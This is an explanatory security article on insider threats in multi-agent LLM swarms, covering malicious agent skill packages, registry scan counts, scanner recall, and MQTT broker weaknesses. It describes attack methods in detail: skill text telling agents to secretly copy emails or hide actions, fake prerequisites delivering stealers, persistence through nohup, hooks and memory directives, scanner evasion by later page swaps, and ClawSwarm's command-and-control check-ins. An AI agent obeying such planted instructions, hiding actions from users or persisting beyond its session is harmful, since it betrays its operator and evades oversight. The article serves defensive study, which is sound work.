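# Rogue agents and compromised skill packages as insider threats in multi-agent LLM systems

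## Agents, skills, message brokers and the three attackers

An *agent* is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to choose actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line, a web browser or a light switch. In a multi-agent LLM system, several agents divide a job among themselves and coordinate by sending messages. These agents form a *swarm*. They often run on separate machines, each of which is called a *node*.

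In security, an insider threat usually means the danger that someone with legitimate access to an organisation will harm it. Parts of a swarm also have legitimate access. An agent may work against the group, or an add-on that the owner installed to give an agent a new ability may contain a program that connects itself to the group's message channel. Either attack starts inside the defences against outsiders. How far it gets depends on what the add-on is, whose permissions it has and how much the channel checks.

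### A household with three agents

*Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the weak points of a three-node agent swarm that was also in daily use for home automation and research coordination. Rupert, the orchestrator, runs on a Mac mini and uses Claude Opus 4.6. Percy, a mobile agent, runs on a Motorola phone and uses Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jeeves runs on a small Intel computer and uses GPT-5.2. It connects the swarm to the home-automation program Home Assistant, and through it to five Philips Hue lights, three smart switches, two motion sensors, a camera, a speaker and a microphone. The agents use OpenClaw, an open-source framework for always-on agents with access to their user's files and accounts.

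The lights and switches are fixed endpoints, not agents. They respond to whatever arrives through the bridge, so a message that Jeeves accepts can change something physical in the house.

The three machines connect over Tailscale, a private encrypted network, and the message channel is not exposed to the public internet. The agents' calls to their language models do go outside the house, to the model providers' servers. The swarm later grew to five nodes, with a second phone agent and a record-keeping agent that issues no commands, but the main measurements come from the first three. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether results from one household, with one message server and one private network, hold elsewhere.

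The swarm's agents exchange messages over MQTT, a lightweight protocol common in connected devices. They use it because the home-automation equipment already did. Every decision, command, status report and audit record now passes through MQTT, so the swarm's security depends largely on that of a protocol designed for sensor readings.

### Skills, plug-ins and remote tools

A *skill package*, or skill, is a folder that an agent loads to gain an ability. According to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of skills from two public registries, a skill usually contains a text file called SKILL.md and may include helper scripts in Python, Shell or JavaScript. SKILL.md opens with a short metadata header, followed by instructions in plain language. Several coding agents support the format, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. A hypothetical lighting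 skill for Jeeves might contain a page on what the household means by "evening" and a script that calculates the time of sunset.

Installing a skill, loading it and running its scripts are separate events. Installation puts the skill's folder on the machine. The user usually does this, but *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also considers an agent that searches a marketplace and installs a skill on its own after a harmless request. Loading adds the skill's instructions to the model's context, and the metadata helps match a skill to a request. To trigger suspect skills in test containers, Liu and colleagues used the documented entry points, along with inputs that a language model had written from the skills' descriptions. A script runs only when the agent or the user starts it, which may be much later or never.

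Liu and colleagues report that installing a skill typically gives it full local user privileges, with minimal scrutiny or confirmation. A skill's file can list the tools it will use, but Niu and colleagues point out that on OpenClaw this list automatically approves those tools and does not restrict the skill to them. Unless the operator has added another barrier, the sunset script can therefore read any file and open any network connection that the user can.

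A skill can do harm even if it contains no code. Niu and colleagues observe that skill instructions, the user's request and any files the agent has read share one context window (the text a model takes in at once), with no isolation between them. A sentence in SKILL.md can therefore steer the agent much as a sentence from the user can.

A *plug-in* is an add-on that the agent's host program loads as code. In OpenClaw the host is the gateway, the permanent process that loads skills, passes on tool calls and stores memory, and plug-ins run inside it. Niu and colleagues liken skills to applications that a user installs and plug-ins to extensions of the operating system. Plug-in code runs without passing through the language model, so a cautious model offers no protection against it. Skills and plug-ins are not always separate, because on some platforms a skill can bundle a plug-in.

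Agents also call tools on remote servers, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for such calls. The tool's code runs on a machine that someone else administers, and the agent receives a result, which may be false or contain text that misleads the model. A skill's script runs as its own process on the Mac mini, but calling a remote tool does not give that tool a process there.

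### One command through the broker

Agents in the swarm exchange messages through a server, which most people call the *broker*. OASIS's *MQTT Version 5.0* (2019), the standard for the MQTT protocol, describes this server and the clients that send and receive messages through it. A client is any program or device that uses MQTT, so it can be a short script with no agent behind it.

Suppose the operator asks Rupert to turn off a lamp.

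1. **Connect.** The agents' clients each open a connection to the broker on the Mac mini. A client gives an identifier and, where the broker requires them, a user name and password.
2. **Subscribe.** Jeeves's client asks the broker for messages on a particular *topic*, which is simply a label. In this swarm every agent has an inbox topic of its own.
3. **Publish.** Rupert's client sends the broker a message that bears the label of Jeeves's inbox. Inside is a structured envelope: the sender's name, the type of message, a timestamp, an identifier that links related messages, and the instruction itself.
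4. **Deliver.** The broker compares the label with the subscriptions it holds and forwards the message to the clients whose subscriptions match.

Jeeves then reads the lamp's state from Home Assistant, sends the command to switch it off and reads the state again to confirm. A copy of the message goes to a shared mirror topic, which feeds a Telegram chat where a person can watch the traffic.

The broker delivers messages by matching their labels to subscriptions. A subscription may contain wildcards that match many labels at once, so a single client can request the contents of several inboxes. OASIS describes the protocol as "agnostic to the content of the payload". In this swarm the sender's name is part of the payload, so the broker passes it on, and the protocol does not check it against the client that sent the message.

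### What the broker checks and what an access list adds

How much a broker checks before it accepts a client depends on the software and its settings. Zhan and colleagues do not name their broker. In Mosquitto, an open-source broker, the default changed with version 2.0. According to Mosquitto's *Authentication methods*, earlier versions let clients connect without authentication by default. Since 2.0, the operator has to choose a password file, an authentication plug-in, anonymous access, or a combination of these.

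Mosquitto's *Migrating to 2.0* describes one exception. A broker with no configured listener accepts connections only from its own machine and requires no password for them. A swarm spread over several machines could not work in that mode. But under this default, any program on the broker's machine can connect without a password, which would include a skill's script on the Mac mini.

A password controls whether a client may connect. To control what the client may do once connected, the operator needs an *access list*, the broker's rules on which client may publish or subscribe to which topic. In Mosquitto, a rule can build the user name into the topic so that, for instance, each sensor may write only to the topic that carries its own name. The MQTT standard recommends such controls but does not require them. Its security chapter, which Solace's *Security (non-normative)* reproduces, says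 that a broker "should" check whether a client may use the identifier it presents and "should" restrict the topics open to it. Text proposed on the OASIS issue tracker specifically suggests limiting very broad subscriptions, such as the wildcard for all topics.

Zhan and colleagues found no topic access lists in the default deployment or in the open-source agent frameworks they used. With such a list, the operator could allow only Rupert to publish to Jeeves's inbox and only Jeeves to read from it. Percy's client could then no longer send Jeeves an order about the lights.

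Such a list grants rights by credentials, however, so a program that presents Rupert's user name and password gets Rupert's rights. And where two agents may both write to one inbox, the list doesn't stop either from signing with the other's name. The receiving agent cannot verify which of them sent a message through MQTT alone. The machine-to-machine standards body oneM2M says that in systems that follow its specification, clients never authenticate each other directly and instead trust the server to do it.

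### Insiders who are not employees

Official definitions of an insider mostly refer to people. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as "any person who has or had authorized access" to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. The threat is that this person will use the access to do harm, intentionally or not. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference document for internet engineers, is more useful for software because it defines an insider as an "entity" with authorised access that uses it in ways the party who granted it did not approve. The matching entry for outsiders, *outside(r) threat* from the US standards institute NIST, also uses the word, referring to an "unauthorized entity outside the security domain".

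In a swarm, an *insider* is an attacker who uses access the system has granted to one of its own parts. An *outsider* starts without such access and has to steal, guess or seize it.

Much of the thinking about employees as insider threats also applies to agents and skills. CISA counts careless and accidental acts as insider threats, as well as malicious ones, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020) likewise covers those who act "maliciously or unintentionally". An agent that follows a hostile instruction in a document it was asked to summarise resembles an employee who opens an infected attachment. CISA also has a category for third parties, such as contractors and vendors, who are outside the organisation but have some access to its systems. The publisher of a skill is in much the same position, though usually without a contract. CISA's definition also includes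 people who had access in the past, and a broker password may similarly go on working after the phone that used it has left the swarm.

The idea of motive applies poorly to software. CISA traces intentional harm to personal benefit or grievance, such as a missed promotion. A script has neither, and any motive belongs to whoever wrote it. It is harder to say whether a language-model agent can have something like a motive, but the operator can limit what the agent can reach without knowing. A *rogue agent* is therefore best defined by its conduct, as a recognised member of the swarm that works against its operator's purpose, for whatever reason.

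Deterrence mostly fails as well. The prospect of prosecution or losing a job deters a person who can foresee it. It may deter a skill's publisher, if anyone can identify the publisher, but it has no effect on a copy of the skill already on the machine.

CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) lists the steps it recommends when an employee has to leave: remove physical and remote access according to risk, recover equipment, and prevent unescorted entry afterwards. Dismissing an agent is easier in one respect, because an operator can revoke its password and delete its folder within minutes. It is harder in another, because a skill, unlike a departing employee, can leave behind instructions that the successor will follow. The attacks that Niu and colleagues test include skills that write directives into an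 agent's long-term memory, where they can survive a gateway restart. Deleting the skill's folder does not by itself remove those directives, and restoring the agent from a backup may bring back the same memory and skills.

Official guidance has only begun to cover this kind of software. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* notes that the revised guide adds material on artificial intelligence. According to Security Today's summary of that material, people with privileged access might poison training data or leak secrets through unapproved AI systems, and outside attackers might deceive staff with deepfakes. The insider in that summary is still human, but SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) names machine identities in its headline and mentions the growing number of AI agents inside companies.

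### The three attackers

Zhan and colleagues assume an attacker with one of three capabilities:

- **Remote network access**, for example through stolen credentials or an exposed MQTT port. In the household this would mean getting onto the private network first, since the broker is not open to the internet. As a real case of stolen credentials at scale they cite the breach of some 7,000 DJI Romo robot vacuums in February 2026.
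- **Physical access to a node**, for example a stolen phone or a connection through the USB debugging port. Percy's phone is the obvious candidate, as it is the one node that leaves the house.
- **A rogue agent within the swarm**. The example they give is a compromised skill package that installs a malicious MQTT client.

The third entry uses "rogue agent" for two different things. One is a client that a skill has installed, which is a program with a connection to the broker. It needs no language model and no role in the swarm, and the operator never approved it. The other is an agent such as Percy turning against the household. Percy would have an approved connection, a name that the other agents know and a history of ordinary requests. The first is better called an *unauthorised client*, which leaves "rogue agent" for the second. Both are insiders, because the skill installed the unauthorised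 client using access that the operator gave the skill.

The broker can keep the unauthorised client out by requiring credentials that the skill cannot obtain. This does not stop a rogue Percy, which has its own credentials and can send harmful messages under its real name.

The experiments also don't cover the example of a compromised skill package, which is a supply-chain attack. Zhan and colleagues exclude supply-chain attacks and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in what a model reads) because neither depends on where the agents run. Their tests begin with a malicious client that can already reach the broker, so they provide evidence about what such a client can do, but not about how easily a skill could put one there.

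## How malicious skill packages reach agents, and how many are caught

Someone has to publish a skill, the owner or an agent has to install it, and some part of it has to run before it can put a message client on the household's network. Most of the malicious skills that researchers have caught steal passwords, access keys or cryptocurrency. A skill that looks for a message broker could take the same route.

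### From a registry to a running program

People mostly find skills through public catalogues called registries. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could upload to ClawHub, the OpenClaw project's marketplace, according to The Hacker News. Two other large registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, mostly list skills they find in public GitHub repositories. Liu and colleagues found that neither enforced any vetting in January 2026, so an attacker could get a malicious skill listed without submitting it.

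A malicious skill has to look useful or familiar enough for someone to choose it. One publisher in Liu and colleagues' data issued 85 skills, each of which used a different company's brand. The brands spanned 15 industries, and every skill gave the same assurance that the user's credentials were safe. On ClawHub, attackers used misspellings of the marketplace's name, or offered cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube tools and connections to Google Workspace. A subtler attacker copied a legitimate presentation skill almost word for word and added three lines that had the agent run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files.

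Installing a skill only copies a folder. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. They point out that the agent framework does not run a skill's setup script automatically, but the model reads SKILL.md every time it uses the skill. Risky setup commands, such as downloading a program and running it without inspecting it, were 6.6 to 22.8 times as common in SKILL.md as in the setup scripts. Li and colleagues were studying honest authors' mistakes, so many of these commands are probably careless rather than hostile. But they make it normal for a skill to have an agent download more software, so an attacker's version doesn't stand out.

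*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill's metadata when a session starts and the rest of SKILL.md only when a request matches the description. With the lighting skill on Jeeves, the short description would stay in the model's context all day, and the full text would be added when someone mentioned a lamp. An attacker can abuse each part of the skill, using the metadata to give it a false identity, the instructions to mislead the model, and the scripts to do the same damage as any malicious code.

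In the most common attack, a skill's SKILL.md has a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install other software first. The harmful program comes with that software, so the skill itself contains none. In the campaign that the security company Koi named ClawHavoc, the section sent Windows users to a password-protected archive containing a trojan that recorded keystrokes. It gave Mac users a script to paste into the terminal, and the script eventually fetched Atomic Stealer, a password-stealing program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Guo and colleagues compare the method to a phishing email, except that the reader may now be an agent, which treats the download as another step in its task.

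### Hostile code and hostile text

Liu and colleagues distinguish *code-level attacks*, in which a script does the harm, from *instruction-level attacks*, in which the skill's text directs the agent to do it. In a code-level attack from their data, a calculator skill did arithmetic but also gave an outsider a command line on the user's machine. In an instruction-level attack, an email skill's text directed the agent to send the attacker a blind copy of every message and not to mention it. Another skill's text prohibited the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions.

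Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills. Of these, 110 fetched and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's instructions, 16 tried to override the instructions without fetching and running outside code, and eight did both. A scanner built to detect one approach is likely to miss skills that use only the other.

Liu and colleagues also report that 84.2% of the individual malicious features were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in script files. The SKILL.md figure includes features that don't work by persuasion, such as a written command to download and run a program, whose effect is ordinary code execution. Features that manipulate the agent or its context make up 33.1% of the total. Guo and colleagues add a mixed type, in which the text has the agent save a settings file that a script later loads. The text and the script may each look harmless on their own.

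Most defences against prompt injection assume that software can separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. When an agent summarises a web page, the page is data, and any instruction inside it is suspect. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes three families of defence built on this idea. One monitors the model's internal activity for signs that it has begun to follow new instructions. Another trains the model to prefer the user's instructions to any in outside text. The third splits the agent in two, so that the part that reads outside text cannot choose actions.

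A skill defeats all three because it is external text that is supposed to direct the agent. It can't do its job if the operator treats it as data, but treating it as instructions gives a hostile sentence the same authority as the legitimate ones around it. Test results support this. Attention Tracker, a detector from the first family, flagged every malicious skill in Guo and colleagues' benchmark, but also all 4,000 benign ones. On Etteib and colleagues' sample it scored 0.564, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

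A detector therefore has to judge whether an instruction serves the skill's advertised purpose. For example, a skill that deploys websites has a reason to read a server password, but a lighting skill doesn't.

### How many skills are malicious

Liu and colleagues set a high standard of proof. They started with 98,380 skills listed on the two GitHub-based registries in January 2026 and narrowed them down in three steps.

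1. They searched the scripts and SKILL.md files for 14 suspicious patterns, with GPT-5.2 as a second reader of the text. This left 4,287 candidates.
2. They ran each candidate for up to a minute in an isolated container baited with fake API and SSH keys. In 762 cases something suspicious happened, such as an attempt to send the bait out.
3. Two researchers read the logs and code of those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

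That is 0.16% of the total. Most of the 605 skills eliminated at the last step were legitimate tools with alarming behavior, such as software for testing network security.

The true number is higher. When the researchers re-examined 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, they found that 1.9% were attacks the tests had missed, which would mean about 80 more attacks in the full set. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired within the minute, and it is unclear how many of these would have done harm. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

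The publisher of the 85 brand imitations accounts for 54.1% of the confirmed cases, so averages over the 157 largely describe one operation.

One of the 14 patterns was network scanning, in which a program probes the network for other machines. No confirmed skill did this. Liu and colleagues explain that skills work in "pre-authenticated environments", where scanning offers little advantage. The explanation fits the household, where a program on the Mac mini need not search for a broker whose address the agent already uses. A defender who watches only for scanning traffic may therefore miss an attack. Still, two of the 157 skills contained private network addresses, which Liu and colleagues read as a sign that the attacker meant to move on to other machines. And because the bait consisted of API and SSH keys, a skill written to attack a message broker might have done nothing in those containers.

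Koi's audit of ClawHub found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or almost 12%, according to The Hacker News. The ClawHavoc campaign accounted for 335 of them. The others included working tools with hidden backdoors and a skill that sent the agent's credentials to an outside address.

Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, of which 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite. Two accounts had published 569 of them. The collection can't be used to estimate an infection rate, and it overrepresents known campaigns, because the researchers started from published reports of attacks and then added more skills from the same accounts. Twelve skills targeted the agent itself rather than the computer. One changed the agent's session settings so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

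Two later studies scanned more than one registry. Etteib and colleagues ran an automatic detector over 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and Skills.sh, and reviewers confirmed 131 as malicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used language models to assess 6,309 skills from skillsmp and ClawHub in July and August 2026, and classified 338 as malicious or suspicious based on the models' scores.

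| Count | Registry and date | Skills examined | What counted as malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etteib and colleagues | LobeHub, ClawHub, Skills.sh; 2026 | 134,934 | 131 flagged by a model and confirmed by reviewers | 0.10% |
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest, skillsmp; January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 with harmful behaviour that reviewers confirmed | 0.16% |
| Snyk, as cited by Guo and colleagues | ClawHub; 2026 | 3,984 | 76 confirmed payloads | 1.9% |
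| Pandey and colleagues | skillsmp, ClawHub; July–August 2026 | 6,309 | 338 above a threshold on a model's score | 5.4% |
| Koi, as reported by The Hacker News | ClawHub; early 2026 | 2,857 | 341 found in an audit | 11.9% |

The largest gap between the reported rates is due to campaigns, because one attacker with a template can multiply a registry's rate of malicious skills within weeks. Without the ClawHavoc campaign, Koi's count falls to six malicious skills in 2,857, or about 0.2%, close to Liu and colleagues' figure for different registries. Their figure would fall to 0.07% without the brand imitator.

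The measured share of malicious skills depends on the date of the count because the registries grew so fast. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2026 statement by Cisco that ClawHavoc had planted over 800 skills, roughly 20% of ClawHub. Li and colleagues counted 48,682 skills on ClawHub that month, of which 800 would be less than 2%. Cisco's percentage is evidently based on a much smaller, probably earlier, count of the registry. Removals also lower the share; Etteib and colleagues confirmed only 48 malicious skills among the 30,228 they collected from ClawHub.

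Different definitions account for much of the rest. Liu and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only if they could observe harmful behaviour. Pandey and colleagues report a model's verdict, which stayed the same 84% of the time when they rescanned 89 skills. About a third of the skills they found with any threat signal were openly offered as hacking tools.

Based on these counts, the risk of getting a malicious package seems to be a few in a thousand for someone who installs an ordinary skill in a month without a campaign. It is much higher for someone who searches for a cryptocurrency tool during a campaign.

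### What the scanners catch

People cannot read every skill in a registry of tens of thousands, and running a capable language model over every page is expensive. Etteib and colleagues reduce the cost with a two-stage detector called Locate-and-Judge.

1. A parser cuts the skill into short passages along its headings, paragraphs, lists and code blocks.
2. A very small language model, the *locator*, reads the whole skill. Attention weights show how strongly a model draws on each token (a word or part of a word) as it processes the text. The locator's weights are averaged for each token over its last four layers, all their attention heads and the closing tokens of the prompt. The score of a passage is the sum over its tokens, and the five highest-scoring passages go forward.
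3. A larger model, the *judge*, reads those five passages with a little context and gives each a probability that it contains a malicious instruction. If the highest probability exceeds a fixed threshold, the detector flags the skill.

The design assumes that an agent obeys only sentences that draw its attention, so a working attack should rank high even among legitimate instructions. The judge read about a third as much text as it would have by reading every skill in full, and scanning all 134,934 skills cost an estimated $34.

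In a laboratory test with 21 planted attacks, the detector caught 52% and raised no false alarms. The locator kept the planted passage in 86% of the attacks, so the judge was responsible for most of the misses.

Results on the real registries are harder to interpret. Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and classed 131 as malicious, 80 as hacking tools that did not attack their own user, and 27 as false alarms. They could not agree on the other 121. Etteib and colleagues report a precision of 83%, which leaves out the hacking tools and the disputed skills. If all the disputed skills were harmless, precision would be 47%. Only a comparison scan, in which the judge read each skill in full, caught 22 of the 131 malicious skills. Thirteen of those 22 hid an encoded installation command in a line that the parser had not separated from the surrounding text.

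The detector also checks each skill separately, so it may pass a harmless-looking skill that has the agent install a second, malicious one. It mainly analyzes text, so it doesn't replace examining the scripts.

Etteib and colleagues then tried two production scanners on 78 of the reviewed skills, 65 of them malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector caught 13 of the 65 malicious skills, a recall of 0.20, and Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 10, a recall of 0.15. Most of the 65 were not well hidden. The researchers' own scans had flagged all 78, so the sample excluded any skill that only NVIDIA's or Cisco's scanner would catch. The comparison therefore shows that both scanners miss many real attacks, but not what share they would catch across a whole registry.

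Guo and colleagues built a broader benchmark, with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. They generated 3,214 of the malicious skills to cover 108 combinations of method, harm and hiding place. They tested twelve scanner set-ups on the benchmark. The table gives five of them, with results for the whole benchmark and for the 703 skills found in the wild.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, whole benchmark | Benign skills wrongly flagged, of 4,000 | Caught among the 703 wild skills |
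|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 98.4% | 937 | at least 92% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 98.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 | 74.0% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 | 77.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 | 87.9% |

(Sentry's figure in the last column is a minimum worked out from its results on the four commonest types of attack.)

VirusTotal, Google's service for checking files against many antivirus engines, did very well on the wild skills but poorly on the benchmark as a whole. It caught 99.3% of the wild skills that delivered malware, as the last big campaign, ClawHavoc, did, but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials. An operator who chose a scanner for its results on ClawHavoc might therefore miss the next campaign if it used a different kind of attack.

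The detection rate of Cisco's scanner also depends heavily on its mode. Without its language model, it caught 35.6% of the malicious skills. Etteib and colleagues describe the tool they tested as a keyword scanner, which would explain much of the gap between their result and the 92.7% in the table.

Most scanners have the most trouble detecting text-only attacks. AI-Infra-Guard detected 99.2% of malicious code attacks but 74.8% of prompt injections. Some of the missed attacks may be harmless, since the benchmark includes generated attacks even when the test agent recognised and refused them.

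When malicious skills are rare, even a scanner with high recall can produce mostly false alarms. If 0.2% of ClawHub's 48,682 skills were malicious, there would be about 97. At the rates in the table, Sentry's scanner would catch nearly all of them but also flag some 11,400 benign skills, more than a hundred for each malicious one. VirusTotal would wrongly flag only about 50 skills but catch only about 21 of the 97. The benchmark may also understate VirusTotal's false-alarm rate, because the benign skills in it had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal.

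Newer detectors still make mistakes. Ou and colleagues built one that runs on small local models. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.905 on Guo and colleagues' benchmark but 0.807 on a benchmark built from the real attacks that Liu and colleagues confirmed.

### When the content changes after the review

A scanner examines a package as it is on the day of the scan, but the package can direct the agent to a web page, which its owner can rewrite later.

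In June 2026 the security firm AIR used a harmless payload to show how an attacker could change what a skill does after scanners have cleared it. According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill posed as a helper for Google's Stitch. It contained no setup instructions and instead referred the agent to documentation on a website that AIR controlled. The link first led to the real Stitch documentation, and scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into the Skills.sh registry cleared the skill. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

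Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that AIR promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement. AIR, which sells security and so has an interest in the figure, says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Whatever the true number, a second scan of the package would have found the same clean files as the first.

Skills written in good faith have a similar weakness when they rely on outside software. Of the 2,871 such listings in Pandey and colleagues' sample, 2,830 have at least one component that isn't pinned to a specific version. The agent then gets whatever version is current, so someone who takes over that component can change what the skill does without editing the skill itself.

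### Vetting at the registries

ClawHub responded to the first wave of attacks in February 2026 by letting signed-in users report skills and, by default, hiding any skill with more than three separate reports. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) describes the scanning that followed. ClawHub computes a digital fingerprint of each published skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If there is no match, a language-model tool called Code Insight examines the files. ClawHub approves skills the tool finds benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans all active skills daily. The maintainers called the system "not a silver bullet" because a well-hidden instruction may get through.

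Malicious skills have appeared since, and some may have got through the checks. On 25 June 2026, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills on ClawHub, including two that stole data from Macs. According to Ou and colleagues, CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, described a fake "DeepSeek-Claw" skill the same month that tricked developers and agents into running a malicious installation.

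Maintainers removed or delisted all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported to them, though users had been exposed to some of these for up to three months.

By August 2026, according to Pandey and colleagues, skillsmp's documentation described automatic scanning at installation, an improvement since January. They found no documented requirement that ClawHub review skills before publication. This is consistent with the VirusTotal scans if they run after a skill is submitted and no person has to approve it. Pandey and colleagues did not test either registry's controls. They compared the rates of threat signals, 6.6% on skillsmp and 3.6% on ClawHub, but the samples differ too much to show which policy works better. Popularity is not a substitute for vetting either, because the rate on skillsmp did not fall as the number of stars rose, and on ClawHub only the most and least downloaded groups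 differed clearly.

### Harmless intent, wide access

Scanners and reviewers try to detect whether a skill's author means harm, but Pandey and colleagues also measured what each skill could do once installed. Half of the 6,309 listings showed evidence that they could run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could use credentials. Seven in ten had at least one of these capabilities, while 5.4% received a threat verdict. Of the 1,621 listings with the most serious exposure, 1,306 looked benign.

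The benign verdicts appear sound, since reviewers read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full and found no missed threat. But users can hardly see how much access they are granting. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with readable metadata named any tools, and 59% of those 770 understated what the skill could do.

Wide access lets attackers exploit mistakes by honest skill authors. Li and colleagues confirmed that 315 skills on ClawHub could run input from the agent as code. They then ran 200 flagged skills with a live agent that also read text containing a planted command. The command ran in 48.5% of cases, nearly always because the agent passed it to the shell before the skill had started. The command reached a flaw in the skill in only 5.0% of cases. Scanning for flawed skills would therefore have prevented few of these attacks, and the agent's handling of outside text mattered more.

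A lighting skill that passes every scan may thus still reach the broker, unless the operator has isolated it.

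## How an installed skill becomes a message client

To join a message channel, a script needs network access, a credential that the channel's server accepts, a name to use there, and a way to keep running after the task that started it ends. If the agent is to act on incoming messages, something must also put them where the language model will read them.

How hard it is for a skill to get what it needs to become a message client depends on who runs the channel. An *outward client* enrols the victim's agent in a network that someone else runs. An *inward client* joins the victim's own swarm, like the malicious MQTT client in the threat model of Zhan and colleagues. Researchers have found outward clients in public registries, while the evidence for inward clients comes from separate tests of the steps involved.

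### What the host supplies and what the client leaves behind

A skill reaches the server through the machine it runs on. According to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), a typical OpenClaw deployment gives the agent a shell, the file system and outbound network access by default. ZeroClaw, a rewrite of OpenClaw, has a stricter policy that limits which commands may use the outbound network.

An outward client on a default installation can therefore reach any server on the internet, but it will probably be one that the household's machines have never contacted. The operator can spot this in DNS lookups, the requests that turn a domain name into a network address, but not by watching the broker. When Zhan and colleagues forced Percy to fall back on a cloud model, the MQTT traffic looked normal, and only a capture of network traffic revealed the lookups of the outside provider. An inward client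 is harder to see on the network because all three machines already connect to the broker, so one more connection from the same address looks ordinary.

An outward client can get credentials easily, because the operator of the outside network wants new members and can issue a key to anyone who asks. A skill can also come with credentials. Liu and colleagues found a skill called Lark Agent whose settings file contained credentials that connected every installer's agent to a tool server in the attacker's workspace.

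If the swarm's own broker has a password, an inward client needs it. Jeeves's client has to present that password whenever it reconnects, so the machine normally holds a copy that Jeeves's software can read. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that OpenClaw's main session has no sandbox by default. A script started from that session can therefore usually read the same copy. Few home computers record which program read which file. Guo and colleagues observe that an attacker can pass off credential access as authentication setup and a hostile command as the start of a helper program, so even an operator who watches the agent at work might not object.

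Whoever writes an MQTT client chooses both the identifier it gives the broker and the sender's name it puts in each message. A new identifier would appear in the broker's connection log, if the operator keeps one. Reusing Percy's identifier would keep a new one out of the log, but the MQTT standard requires a broker to disconnect the existing client when a second one connects with the same identifier. If both clients reconnect automatically, they will keep disconnecting each other.

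A script can outlast the task that started it by moving into the background. One of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed used nohup, a standard command that keeps a program running after its terminal closes. The program appears in the list of running processes and stops when the machine restarts, unless something starts it again. Agent frameworks offer several ways to restart it. For example, OpenClaw has a "heartbeat" that triggers actions without a user request, and it reads certain start-up files in every session.

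Some frameworks also have *hooks*, commands that the host program runs automatically when certain events occur. Liu and colleagues found hooks in Claude Code that monitored the agent's every action, sent the results to outside servers and copied the agent's memory when the session ended. Two other skills stayed dormant until a codeword arrived through the hook system. No hook process has to run between events, so the operator has to look for hooks in the settings files.

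The simplest way to pass messages to the agent is to write them to a file in its workspace, where anyone who looks can see the file and its growth. An inward client can often skip this step. To have Jeeves turn off a lamp, for example, it can publish to Jeeves's inbox, and Jeeves's approved client will deliver the message.

### ClawSwarm

The best-documented outward client belongs to ClawSwarm, a network that recruits agents through ClawHub. The security company Manifold reported on it in April 2026. ThreatCluster's *ClawSwarm Campaign Co-opts AI Agents for Crypto Mining*, a summary of that report, counts 30 skills from one publisher with about 9,800 downloads in total. Some are named like ordinary utilities, such as Cron Helper and Agent Security.

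The main skill, whose contents appear in ClawHub's *ClawSwarm* listing, works as follows.

1. **Registration.** A script finds a name for the agent, for instance in the identity file in its workspace. It sends the name to an outside server with a description and a list of the agent's capabilities.
2. **Storage.** The server returns an identifier and a secret. The script saves them in a file that only the user's account can read.
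3. **Check-in.** The skill's text encourages the agent to fetch a personalised page from the server every 30 minutes and to follow the instructions on it.
4. **Work.** The network offers tasks with payment in HBAR, a cryptocurrency, along with a reputation score and a social feed.

ClawHub's *ClawSwarm* audit, which includes findings from NVIDIA's scanner, classifies the check-in as a command-and-control pattern, the way a botnet's operator sends orders to captured machines. The server's operator can rewrite the page at any time, as AIR did in its test, and can also message each agent separately. The audit also objects that the text promises earnings and reputation, then presents regular obedience as a condition of staying active.

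A second skill makes the connection continuous. According to ClawHub's *ClawSwarm Real-Time Client* listing, it is mainly one Python file that opens a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open. The client logs in with its key, joins named channels and receives messages as members send them. If the connection drops, it retries at increasing intervals. It can run as part of the agent's own program or separately in the background, where it writes incoming messages to swarm-inbox.md in the agent's workspace "for your agent to process".

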